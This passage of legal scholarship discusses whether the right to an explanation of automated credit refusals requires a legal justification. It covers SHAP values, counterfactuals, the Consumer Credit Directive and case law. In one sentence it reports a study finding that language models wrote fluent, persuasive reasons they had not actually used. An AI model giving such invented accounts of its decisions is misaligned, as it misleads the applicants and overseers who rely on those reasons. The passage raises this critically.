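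Górski therefore reads the right to an explanation broadly, to include a legal justification of the decision. He borrows from the philosophy of science the distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge does not have to disclose the brain activity behind a ruling, but does have to state the facts and the law and show how the result follows from them. Reporting an expert witness's conclusion is not enough. Górski argues that a bank relying on a credit score should likewise state the facts of the application and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and explain how they justify the refusal. He finds support in the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires the lender to explain the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) also argues that transparency must be linked to justification,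 and that counterfactual and contrastive explanations cannot show that a statistical inference was legitimate.

This criticism is fair when applied to a SHAP chart alone. It is less convincing against the full letter, which uses SHAP values to select the reasons but states them as facts about the applicant. Górski accepts that technical output can be raw material for a justification, and suggests that a language model could write one, with logical rules to keep it accurate.

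The best reply to him is that a justification can be a fiction too. Van den Bulck and colleagues found invented reasons that were fluent and persuasive but that the models had not used. The comparison with a judge also fails here, because a judge's written reasons have to support the judgment, and a higher court can overturn it if they do not. If a lender's software refuses an applicant because of her debts and an employee later writes a sensible paragraph about her short employment, she will contest the wrong point. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so the lender has to establish what the model did before it can defend the decision.

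Górski is right that neither SHAP values nor counterfactuals can show why it is reasonable to count a new account against someone. The letter therefore says that customers with newer accounts have missed payments more often, much as the Wiesbaden court required SCHUFA to explain why its data help to predict repayment. The Consumer Credit Directive also limits creditworthiness assessments to relevant financial and economic information that is necessary and proportionate. A lender that has no evidence for such a statement should ask whether it may use that feature.
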